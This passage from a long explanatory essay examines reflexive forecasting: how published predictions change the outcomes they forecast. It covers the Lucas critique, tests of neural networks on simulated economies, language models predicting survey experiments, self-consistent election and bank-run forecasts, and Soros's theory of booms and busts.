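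Trivedi and colleagues' most striking claim is that the pursuit of better performance can be "self-undermining". Their appendix defines this precisely. Let J_train be a system's performance on historical data and J_deploy its performance after others have reacted. The system is self-undermining if

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the system's settings would raise performance fastest. If the product is negative, the small change that most improves the historical score makes real performance worse.

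Suppose a tax agency finds in old tax returns that people who claim large home-office deductions often cheat, and it puts θ units of effort into auditing them. Judging by the old returns, each unit should bring in £1 million. But cheats learn what attracts an audit and switch to other tricks, which costs the agency £θ²/20 million, so it collects £(θ − θ²/20) million. With 10 units it expects £10 million and gets £5 million, and with 20 it expects £20 million and gets nothing. Beyond 10 units, more auditing reduces what the agency collects, even though it should raise more based on the old returns.

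The appendix also gives conditions under which this must happen. Other parties respond to the system in their own best interest, and their responses change smoothly as it changes. The adjustment would have helped if nobody had reacted, and the reactions hurt. By the chain rule of calculus, the total effect of the adjustment is then

direct gain − (harm per unit of reaction × size of the reaction)

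which is negative if the reaction is large enough.

### Does the effect grow with capability?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that weak systems may lead others to adapt only slightly, whereas more capable systems exploit patterns more deeply, which gives others stronger reasons to adapt and so causes sharper changes. If they are right, a superhuman forecaster would do more than a weaker one to destroy the patterns it relies on.

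The formal argument does not establish this, since it has no variable for capability. The proposition applies to "sufficiently aggressive exploitation", but the appendix measures aggressiveness by how strongly others react. The proof therefore shows that a large and harmful enough reaction outweighs the direct gain, which is true but close to what it assumes. Trivedi and colleagues argue informally for the separate claim that capability is linked to large reactions.

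The tax agency shows why the link could be positive or negative. If greater capability means pursuing the old pattern harder, the agency raises its effort from 10 units to 20 and its gain falls from £5 million to nothing. If it means predicting how cheats will respond, the agency stops at 10. It might also choose some audits at random, so that cheats have no safe trick to switch to. Both abilities are forms of capability, and AI progress will presumably improve both.

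The assumption that reactions to a forecast do harm doesn't always hold either. If the audits persuade people to stop cheating altogether, the model's predictions about home-office deductions become wrong, but the agency collects more tax. The proposition covers only self-defeating forecasts. When a forecast is self-fulfilling, as in a bank run, the reaction makes it more accurate.

Trivedi and colleagues' empirical examples show that people adapt, but few show that adaptation makes a system perform worse. For instance, they cite evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation become worse at finding their own way. That may be a loss to those people, but the directions are as good as before. The search-engine example fits better, because whenever engineers change how a search engine ranks pages, website makers work out the new method and exploit it, which degrades the results. Trivedi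 and colleagues also point out that language models with impressive abilities still retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games and fail to coordinate. They argue that if scale were the answer, such failures should diminish as models become more capable. They cite no direct test, which would have similar groups of people follow forecasters of different skill and check whether the better forecasters lost more accuracy.

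A forecaster's influence probably matters more than its capability. Forecasts change behaviour only if people believe them, so even a mediocre forecaster can disturb what it predicts if it has a large following. But people have more reason to follow accurate forecasts, so greater capability would increase their reaction while also making that reaction easier to predict. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

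### Can a forecaster allow for the reaction?

The obvious reply to this case is that a good enough forecaster would include the reaction in its forecast. In the Phillips curve example, someone who knew about πᵉ could have told the government that unemployment would fall to 3% and then return to 5%. Economists soon tried to do this. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to add rational expectations to existing forecasting models, so that the simulated public responds to a change in policy as economic theory predicts. It applies the method to two models of the American economy, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, to simulate different rates of money growth.

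Trivedi and colleagues answer that predicting a strategic world is a different kind of problem, not just a harder one. People who know that a system is predicting them take its predictions into account, so the system has to model how they model it, then how they model that, and so on. It has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it treats people as more passive than they are. There are also too many people, institutions and algorithms to model jointly. And historical data can't show how the world responds to a powerful new system, because the data predate the system.

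The regress is less damaging than it sounds, because a forecaster can skip the levels if it finds a forecast that remains correct when people believe it. Economists handle expectations in their models this way. Such a forecast may not always exist.

The lack of data is a more serious obstacle. Nobody has observed how a country behaves when millions of people consult a superhuman forecaster they trust. The forecaster could reason about this from what people want, as Lucas recommended, but it would then depend on a theory it could not check in advance. If people come to rely on it gradually, it will collect evidence along the way, although it is difficult to learn from outcomes one has influenced.

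### How often the critique matters in practice

The Lucas critique is a claim about what can happen. To find out how often it does, Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the papers that had cited Lucas for tests of it. In the usual test, an economist takes a relation, such as the one between income and the money people hold, and checks whether it changed when policy did. Economists had rebuilt much of their subject around the critique, but in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons reported almost no evidence that it mattered for actual economic relations.

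One answer is that the tests were too weak. In 2001, Jesper Lindé simulated an economy built so that the critique held, then ran the usual test on the simulated data. With as many years of data as economists normally have, the test generally failed to detect the problem, so its failure to detect one in real data is only weak evidence against the critique.

Another answer is that the critique is correct but seldom relevant, because most policy changes are too small to matter. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on this argument, which it takes from Leeper and Zha (2003) and Sims and Zha (2006). If a central bank sets interest rates slightly differently from usual, the public may take years to notice, and the old relations remain a fair guide in the meantime. If it departs from its habits for long enough or far enough, people notice and the relations shift.

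A third answer rests on how often economic relations change. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) says that much research has found shifting parameters in a variety of economic models, and that forecasts which ignore the shifts are flawed. This support is weaker than it may seem, because a relation can shift for reasons unrelated to expectations, such as new technology, an example Lucas himself gave. The 1970s are hard to interpret for the same reason. Inflation and unemployment rose together in many rich countries, as Lucas would have predicted, but the price of oil had also quadrupled, which would have raised both anyway.

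The argument from small changes seems the most useful for thinking about AI. It implies that forecasts can have a modest influence for a long time without damaging the patterns they rely on. It gives little reason to expect the same of a famous forecaster that everyone consults, because people would notice at once when its forecasts changed.

### Do AI models learn relations that survive a change of policy?

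In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economists Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested whether the critique applies to modern AI. They simulated an economy with a standard New Keynesian model, in which households and firms look ahead and the central bank sets interest rates. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the simulated data. They then used it to forecast inflation, the interest rate and the gap between actual and potential output over 50 periods, in versions of the economy that were not in its training data.

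The forecasts followed the simulated economy closely but were slightly too cautious at the extremes. A linear model of the kind Lucas criticised had a mean squared error about ten times as large. A harder test was to trace how a single shock, such as a change in interest rates, affects the economy over time. The transformer usually got the initial direction right and came close to the long-run size of the effect. But the path it predicted in between, which is most of what matters to a central bank, swung too much and sometimes had the wrong sign.

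After readers commented on the post, Gupta and Imas acknowledged that they had given the transformer the parameters of each new economy and the random shocks that hit it. The transformer therefore had the kind of information people have when the government explains its new rule, which is the case Lucas thought forecasters could handle. In a second experiment, a transformer that saw only the economic data still clearly outperformed a standard statistical method with similarly limited information. Gupta and Imas list several questions their test can't answer, including whether the forecasts would remain accurate after an extreme change of policy or a change in the underlying relations.

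A larger test in Wenli Xu's *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) helps with the first of these. Xu trained several kinds of neural network on simulated economies under one policy and tested them under another. The networks had to predict the next period from the current one and the shocks that would occur. On ordinary data from the training policy, their errors were below 0.1, on a scale based on how much the variables normally vary. The table gives the transformer's errors after the policy changed, with the same amount of training data in both columns.

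| Change of policy | Trained on the old policy only | Trained on many policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government spending becomes higher and more persistent | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Government stabilises its debt more aggressively | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two central banks start to respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first change moved the economy into conditions the network had not been trained on, and its forecasts became very inaccurate. The other three kept the economy closer to its usual state, which left less room for error. Xu found the same pattern in three further economies, where a change in unemployment benefits, a carbon tax or the cost of starting a firm created new conditions, with errors ranging from 3.3 to 18.9. This may help explain why Ericsson and Irons found so little, since a relation can depend on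 policy and still look stable through many reforms.

The right-hand column seems to offer only a limited remedy, because the many policies used in training covered the range that Xu then tested, so the network did not have to predict the effects of policies outside it. Nobody could get training data this varied from history, because a country has only one past. Xu generated it from the same economic model that produced the test. Forecasters of a real economy would have to trust their own model of it, and the network would learn any mistakes in that model. The blog post *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* takes Gupta and Imas's result as a sign that general methods with enough computing power will beat models built on human knowledge, as they did in chess. Xu's results suggest that more data of the same kind would not be enough, because the improvement came from a wider range of policies.

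*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's predictions with the results of 70 survey experiments on 119,330 people in the United States. In these experiments, researchers show people different messages and compare their answers to the same questions. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each message. Its predictions of 469 effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of humans. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was still high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorisation alone does not explain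 the accuracy.

The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study. On a second set of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable with those of pooled experts. Predictions of people's actual behaviour can instead understate effects, so no single correction would fix both errors. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (Spotify, 2026) describes a test in which a small model, GPT-4o mini, predicted how often readers would click on alternative headlines. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect.

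Models also do worse when one factor changes the effect of another, as often happens when people react to a forecast. *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviews, cites an attempt to repeat 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the effects in which one factor changed the effect of another.

Newer models may do better, but predicting the size of an effect remains hard even where nothing reacts to the prediction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models could predict the effect of various changes to a machine-learning program on its score. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results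 (R² = 0.49). Reflexivity can't explain those errors, because the forecasts had no effect on the program's score. When a model misjudges how people will react, the cause may likewise be the ordinary difficulty of predicting effect sizes.

None of these experiments tested a public forecast. The simulated households responded to the central bank but never saw the transformer's predictions, and the survey participants did not know what GPT-4 expected of them. The survey result is still relevant because a published forecast is itself a message, so a model that can predict how people respond to messages has part of what it needs to predict their responses to its own forecasts. It would have to get the size of the response right as well as the direction. Suppose 60% of a town would get vaccinated anyway, and a forecaster expects that publishing a high figure will persuade another 10%, so it publishes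 70%. If it has overestimated the response by a factor of two, as GPT-4 did in the surveys, only 65% get vaccinated and the forecast is five points too high.

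## Whether a published forecast can still come true

The forecaster in the vaccination example was looking for a self-consistent forecast, meaning a public forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this search was hopeless in economics, because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecast need not be wrong just because it changes what people do. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.

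### The theorem and its proof

Let P be the published forecast and p the outcome, both between 0 and 1. They could be shares of the vote, for example, or probabilities. Since people react to the forecast, the outcome depends on it:

p = R(P)

The reaction curve R gives the outcome R(P) that would follow if the forecaster published the forecast P. A forecast is self-consistent if P = R(P), so it comes true once published. At least one such forecast exists if R is bounded, meaning that the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a vote share does, and continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount.

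*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple graphical proof for forecasts of a single number. The graph is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reaction curve starts on the left edge at height R(0), which can't be below the diagonal because the diagonal starts at 0. It ends on the right edge at height R(1), which can't be above the diagonal because the diagonal ends at 1. If the curve has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true when published.

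R(P) − P is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

Published election forecasts often come true, so the theorem isn't needed to show that they can. It is more useful for showing what has to go wrong before a correct forecast becomes impossible. It also influenced economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in 1961 when he developed the theory of rational expectations, which Lucas later used, although Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of that theory.

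### Existence, discovery and convergence

Take an election in which a candidate would get 52% of the vote if the forecasts showed a dead heat. When the forecasts put the candidate ahead, some supporters decide that they can safely stay at home. The vote share V is

V = 0.52 − 0.3(P − 0.5)

so each point that the forecast adds above 50% costs the candidate 0.3 points. A pollster who forgets about the reaction publishes 52%, and the candidate gets 51.4%. To find the self-consistent forecast, set V equal to P. This gives 1.3P = 0.67, so P is about 51.5%.

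If voters react five times as strongly, the slope is −1.5 instead of −0.3. A self-consistent forecast still exists, since 2.5P = 1.27 gives P = 50.8%. But a forecaster who doesn't know the curve might look for the self-consistent forecast by publishing a forecast, seeing how people respond, and publishing the response as the next forecast. The table shows the resulting forecasts, starting from 52%.

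| Round | Slope −0.3 | Slope −1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 56.9% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 41.7% |

Each round multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by the slope. The distance shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1, and grows if it is steeper. A vote share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line stops at those limits, and the forecasts on the right end up alternating between them. A more cautious forecaster could move only halfway towards the latest result each time. In the steep case, the forecasts would then be 52.0%, 50.5%, 50.9% and 50.8%, the last of which is the self-consistent forecast.

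The 1954 theorem covers only whether a correct forecast exists, not whether anyone can find it or whether repeated forecasting will settle on it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find the forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction curve, including how far people will believe what it publishes. The correct forecast changes with the level of trust. If only half the voters in the first example believe the forecast, the slope is −0.15 and the self-consistent forecast is 51.7%.

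When people react against a forecast, they also make its errors larger. With a slope of −1.5, a forecast that is one point too high pushes the result 1.5 points too low, so the forecast misses by 2.5 points. The economist Kurt Rothschild studied a related problem in 1964, in a market where farmers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect at harvest. As Palacio-Vera describes the result, if the public forecast is perfect and the market is already stable, the price settles after some shrinking swings. If the forecast is imperfect and people believe it even partly, the price never reaches its equilibrium.

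A forecaster with many similar cases can learn from experience how people react to its forecasts. For example, a hospital might tell thousands of patients their risk of heart disease, which leads some of them to give up smoking. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such a forecaster can become calibrated, both overall and within chosen groups of patients, without knowing in advance how patients will react. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so four times as many patients halve it, which is about as fast as it would shrink if nobody reacted to the forecasts.

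The proof assumes that people keep reacting in the same way, and it needs a large n, but presidential elections happen only once every four years. Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that there have been too few even to tell which forecasters are good (quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, 2024). Learning how voters react to each possible forecast must be even harder. An AI system might do better by reasoning about voters' motives. It might also study thousands of local elections, but it would then have to assume that people react to presidential forecasts much as they do to local ones.

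### Several correct forecasts

A curve can cross the diagonal more than once. For a bank that is sound unless its depositors panic, let P be the published chance that it fails and suppose that the actual chance is

R(P) = 3P² − 2P³

This curve is S-shaped: almost nobody withdraws money when the forecast is low, and almost everybody does when it is high. The equation P = R(P) has three solutions: 0%, 50% and 100%. The bank survives if a trusted forecaster puts its chance of failure at 0%, and fails if the forecaster puts it at 100%. Both forecasts get a perfect Brier score of 0, so a forecaster who aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

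The middle forecast is strange. A forecaster who says 50% about many such banks is perfectly calibrated, since half of them fail. The expected Brier score for a published forecast P works out at

R(P)(1 − P)² + (1 − R(P))P² = 4P²(1 − P)²

which is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. The forecast matches the outcome exactly and still has the worst score of any forecast that could appear. Perdomo proved that this can happen in general, even when a forecaster passes every test of calibration. Someone who looked only at the records would have no sign that the forecasts had any influence, and might conclude that bank failures were simply very hard to predict.

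The 50% forecast is also unstable. Publishing 40% leads to a 35% chance of failure, and publishing 35% leads to 28%. A forecaster who kept publishing the latest result as the new forecast would therefore end up at 0% from a start of 40%, or 100% from a start of 60%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) explains that which extreme a trained AI system would end up at depends on how its developers train it.

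An insolvent bank will fail whatever forecast is published, so its reaction curve is flat at 100% and the only correct forecast is 100%. The forecaster can choose between correct forecasts only when the outcome depends on what people believe.

Palacio-Vera separates such cases by whether people copy the crowd or avoid it. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who take whichever of two roads they expect to be emptier. In Palacio-Vera's model, people repeatedly choose between two actions. After each round, they see what everyone did and correct a fraction α of the error in their expectations.

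When everyone is a tracker, any forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about the situation can be right. The difficulty is getting people to believe the forecast. Suppose the forecaster announces that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half of whatever it announces. Then 7/16 cooperate, as the forecaster privately predicted, and the public forecast is wrong.

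Hermits react in the opposite direction to trackers. If all of them correct their errors in full (α = 1), the crowd swings between the two roads for ever, but if they correct only part of each error, the swings shrink and traffic settles. A mixed crowd also settles, and does so fastest when hermits and trackers are equal in number, because their reactions cancel out. Palacio-Vera concludes that with enough hermits, a forecaster can publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people will believe it.

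This result is more encouraging than Grunberg and Modigliani's, but the forecast becomes correct only once the crowd has settled. A forecast that 60% of drivers will use the motorway might be wrong every day for a month before it comes true. The traffic also has to settle before new roads or habits change where it is heading, and Palacio-Vera doubts that conditions like these often hold. In the case of depositors, the model implies that a very trusted AI forecaster would have a great deal of power, because its forecasts would need only trust to come true.

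### No correct forecast

Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows, because a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in the outcome. Suppose a city calls in extra police whenever the published chance of a riot is 50% or more. The chance of a riot is 10% with the extra police and 90% without them. Any forecast below 50% is too low, because the city doesn't call in the extra police and the true chance is 90%. Any forecast of 50% or more is too high, because the city does call them in and the true chance falls to 10%.

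In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar jump against Simon's election proof. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but 5% of the electorate will switch to the opponent if a forecast shows this candidate winning. A forecast above 50% then produces 47%, and a forecast below 50% produces 52%, so both are wrong. If only 1% would switch, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Scriven thought such jumps plausible in real elections because the predicted winner changes at 50%. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites critics who go further and think that continuous reactions are so unrealistic in social life that the theorem rarely applies.

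Votes come in whole numbers, so no electorate has a strictly continuous reaction curve, but in an electorate of a million, one person's change of mind moves the result by only a millionth. Some forecast will therefore be correct to within a few votes, unless a tiny change in the forecast moves many people at once. Such jumps are less likely when people decide separately, because some voters will react to a forecast of 49% and others only to one of 53%, so the result changes gradually as the forecast rises. Governments and companies are more likely to produce a jump, since they often follow a written rule with a fixed threshold.

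Even a smooth curve may not help much. Suppose the city sometimes calls the extra police when the forecast is a little under 50%, and sometimes fails to when it is a little over, so that the chance of a riot falls steadily from 90% to 10% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%. The curve now crosses the diagonal at 50%, so a correct forecast exists. But a forecaster who publishes 49% by mistake will see riots 90% of the time. And when the correct forecast is published, the police turn up on half the days, more or less at random.

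Perdomo's result does not require continuity, because the forecaster can randomise. In the original example, the forecaster could publish 49.9% on half the days and 50% on the other half. Riots would follow 90% of the first set of forecasts and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. The forecasts would pass any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, but they would be useless to a reader who hadn't worked out that 49.9% means a 90% chance of a riot. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that forecasts are informative when people react to them.

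Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. The paper shows that unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy has no obvious jumps and is otherwise well behaved. If AI systems forecast better by using far more data than people can, the extra data could improve their private forecasts while leaving no correct forecast to publish.

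### A person who wants to be unpredictable

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting lie in making a correct private forecast. Scriven's main argument was that some people's actions can't be correctly forecast even in private. He imagined a contrarian who wants above all to do something other than what a forecaster predicts. The contrarian knows everything the forecaster knows and can draw the same conclusions in time. If this information implies that the contrarian will turn left, the contrarian works that out and turns right. The information therefore never implies a true prediction, even if the forecaster publishes nothing. Scriven thought that people are often in this position in war, business and card games, where they can also choose at random.

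In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the forecaster and the contrarian can finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what the contrarian will do, which depends on the contrarian's calculation, and the contrarian has to copy the forecaster's calculation. The amount of calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish. If only the forecaster finishes, the prediction is right, but a forecaster that can't finish has to guess.

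For any forecaster there could therefore be a contrarian clever enough to defeat it, but this does not show that one contrarian could defeat every forecaster. Scriven's argument still fails if the contrarian has unlimited time, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop calculating. An ordinary person who tried to outthink a superhuman forecaster would presumably fail.

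Publication removes that advantage, because a contrarian can read the forecast instead of calculating it. If the contrarian must choose left or right and always avoids whichever the forecaster calls more likely, the reaction curve jumps as it does in the riot example. A few such people make little difference in a large electorate, though Scriven noted that one rich contrarian could pay for a private poll, work out how the public would react and then upset the result.

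### How strongly people react to election forecasts

How often these problems arise depends on the slope of real reaction curves, which researchers have partly measured for elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first tested how people understand forecasts by showing 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as the equivalent chance of winning. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. People who read that the candidate had the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote.

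The second experiment was a voting game in which 1,171 people played five rounds each. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast with randomly chosen numbers. When a team's forecast chance of winning was 20 points from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points from even, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). Forecasts of the vote share had no detectable effect.

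A forecast that lowers turnout changes the result, and so its own accuracy, only if turnout falls more on one side. In the game, players on the leading team showed no sign of reacting differently from those on the trailing one. Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts affected the two sides unequally in the 2016 presidential election, because the websites that published chances of winning had mostly left-leaning audiences, so Hillary Clinton's supporters were more likely to see that she was the favourite. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

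The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the findings contradicted the paper's argument, since people in the first experiment who read that the chance of winning was 87% put it at only about 70%. Oleg Urminsky's experiments also found that people shown a chance of winning overestimate the lead, but he saw no significant effect on intention to vote among 854 participants. Westwood and colleagues, who had found no clear effect on intentions either, replied that 93% of their respondents said they would vote, which is easy to say, and that the effect appears once voting has a price.

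The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He agreed that these forecasts mislead people about the size of a lead, but didn't know whether they could change the result of an election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed, and most of it concerns polls and early results. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the exit polls were out. By then, though, the election was practically over. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people are more likely to vote if they think a race is close. During the 2010 elections for US state governors, the researchers asked people how close they expected the result to be, showed them polls and asked again. Neither this experiment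 nor a larger one in 2014, which used postcards, found a clear effect on turnout, although nobody knows how many people read the postcards. In another experiment, telephone calls did raise turnout among the people who answered.

A rough calculation shows what effects of this size could do to a forecast. In an example from Gelman, a candidate is expected to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, which gives an 84% chance of winning. Suppose that publishing a 90% chance would keep 3% of the leader's supporters at home and none of the rival's, and that the effect is proportional to how far the published chance exceeds 50%. Publishing 90% would then lower the candidate's expected vote from 52% to 51.2%, so a forecast of the vote share would still be nearly right. But publishing the 84% chance would reduce the true chance to 75%. The forecast that would remain correct after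 publication is 77%.

In a close election, the same reaction from voters could make it harder for a more accurate forecaster to publish a correct chance of winning. A shift of less than a point in the vote barely changes an uncertain forecast, but it can reverse a precise one. Under these assumptions, the slope of the curve for the chance of winning in a tied race is roughly −0.76/σ, where σ is the standard error in points. With σ = 2 the slope is about −0.4, and a forecaster could keep republishing the latest result until it settled. With σ = 0.5 the slope is about −1.5, and the published chances would swing back and forth.

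Polls can also pull people towards the majority. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies. They then told each person that a randomly chosen share of the public, between 20% and 80%, supported each policy, and asked again. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by 8.1 points. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, on which many people had no firm view. It was 6.3 points for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 points for public funding of elections, neither of which was statistically significant. Telling people the probability that a policy would pass, rather than its level of support, had no effect.

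An increase of 8.1 points over a range of 60 is a slope of about 0.14. Rothschild and Malhotra warn of "opinion cascades", in which a majority grows because people see that it is a majority, but at that slope a cascade soon dies out. If support rises by 10 points for some other reason and pollsters keep reporting it, the reports add 1.4 points, then 0.2, and the total rise is about 11.6. For free trade it would be about 13. Only a slope close to 1 would produce a real cascade, although people who see such polls every week might react more than people who saw one once. *Do Polls Influence Opinions?* (2017) reports no feedback loop in a more direct test, in which people answering questions about Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination saw the answers of earlier participants.

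These slopes are modest, so a forecaster could probably publish correct forecasts of vote shares and opinions fairly easily. But depositors and traders have more at stake than voters, who gain almost nothing by matching or avoiding the crowd. Depositors can lose their savings if they are last to withdraw them. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, a fault in the website FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. During the error, the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt also rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, apparently because investors expected a Republican House to mean more inflation.

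## Financial markets, where forecasts move prices

Someone who believes a forecast about a share can buy or sell it within seconds. If enough people do so, the price moves, and the price is often the subject of the forecast. Markets also keep detailed records, so economists know more about how forecasts change prices than about how they change votes.

Economists and investors disagree about whether forecasts that move prices stabilise markets. The investor George Soros thinks that a mistaken forecast can come true for a while because traders act on it, and then lead to a crash. The more common view among economists is that better-informed traders can profit from such mistakes, and that their trading corrects them.

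### Soros's theory of booms and busts

Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, starts from the claims that people in a market never fully understand it and that they change it by acting on their flawed views. An investor cannot independently check whether a company is worth its share price, because the price can affect what the company is worth.

Suppose a company earns £10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns £1 per share. Investors expect fast growth, so they pay £30 a share. The company sells 2 million new shares for £60 million and uses the money to buy dull businesses at ten times their earnings, which adds £6 million a year. It now earns £16 million on 12 million shares, or £1.33 each. Earnings per share have grown as investors forecast, although none of the businesses is run better than before. If the share price had been £10,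 the same sale would have raised £20 million, bought £2 million of earnings and left earnings per share at £1.

Soros thinks that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a housing boom the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of houses doesn't depend on how much banks are willing to lend. Applied to housing, the stages of his typical boom run roughly as follows:

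1. Banks start to lend more freely. House prices edge up, but few people notice.
2. Buyers notice and expect prices to keep rising, so they borrow more and push prices up further. Fewer borrowers default, since anyone in difficulty can sell at a profit. Banks see this good record and relax their standards again.
3. A setback, such as a rise in interest rates, tests the boom. If prices survive it, people become so confident that later setbacks no longer worry them.
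4. Prices get so far ahead of reality that people begin to see the mistake. Many carry on anyway for a while. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said of this period before the 2008 crisis, "We're still dancing."
5. Prices turn down. Owners with large debts have to sell, which lowers prices further, and banks lend less because houses are now worth less as security. The crash is faster than the boom because lenders can force people to sell.
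6. Pessimism goes too far, and prices recover a little.

A forecast of rising prices would be self-fulfilling in the second stage and badly wrong in the fifth. If everyone trusted a public forecast, made during the second stage, that prices would collapse in three years, owners would try to sell before then, buyers would hold back, and prices would fall much sooner. The forecast would get the date wrong, but the early fall would probably do less damage because people would have had less time to build up debt.

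Soros's theory is hard to test. He allows that other forces can stop a boom at any stage, so the theory fits both a price that rises and crashes and one that rises and levels off. He concedes that it is "pseudo-scientific" by the standards of his teacher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must make predictions that could turn out false. He adds that mainstream financial theory is no better. He says he tested his ideas by comparing his expectations with market prices and betting on the difference, and took the loss when he was wrong. He reports that this worked in markets where he could trade cheaply, but not in private companies.

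Soros's success is weak evidence for the theory. He may owe it to judgement he never wrote down, and journals don't publish accounts from investors who lost everything using similar theories. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) suggests a better reply, which is that economists can build this kind of imperfect knowledge into mathematical models and still treat economics as an empirical science.

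Another test of the theory is whether it helps anyone to forecast. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) asked three AI models whether the American stock market would rise or fall in the next month, for each month of 1996–2001 (the dot-com bubble) and 2004–2009 (the financial crisis). The models saw three or five years of past prices, without dates, to make it harder for them to recall what came next. All three got definitions of the boom's stages and, in the fullest version, company earnings and a detailed explanation of reflexivity. The table gives the share of the 144 months that each model predicted correctly.

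| Model | Past prices shown | Stages only | Earnings and full theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 years | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5 years | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 years | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 years | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 years | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 years | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Park argues that the differences between models are not just noise. But someone tossing a coin would score between 42% and 58% in about 19 out of 20 tests of this length, so changes of four or six points could easily be luck. The more interesting result is that once the theory gave Claude an explanation of why prices had run ahead of earnings, Claude predicted falls too early, while the dot-com boom was still going. The models were also predicting past prices, which their answers could not affect, so the study doesn't show how they would do if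 traders followed their advice.

### Trading the error away

In 1953, Milton Friedman made the classic argument that speculation stabilises prices. Speculators make money by buying when a price is too low and selling when it is too high, which pushes the price back towards where it should be. Those who do the reverse lose money and eventually have to stop.

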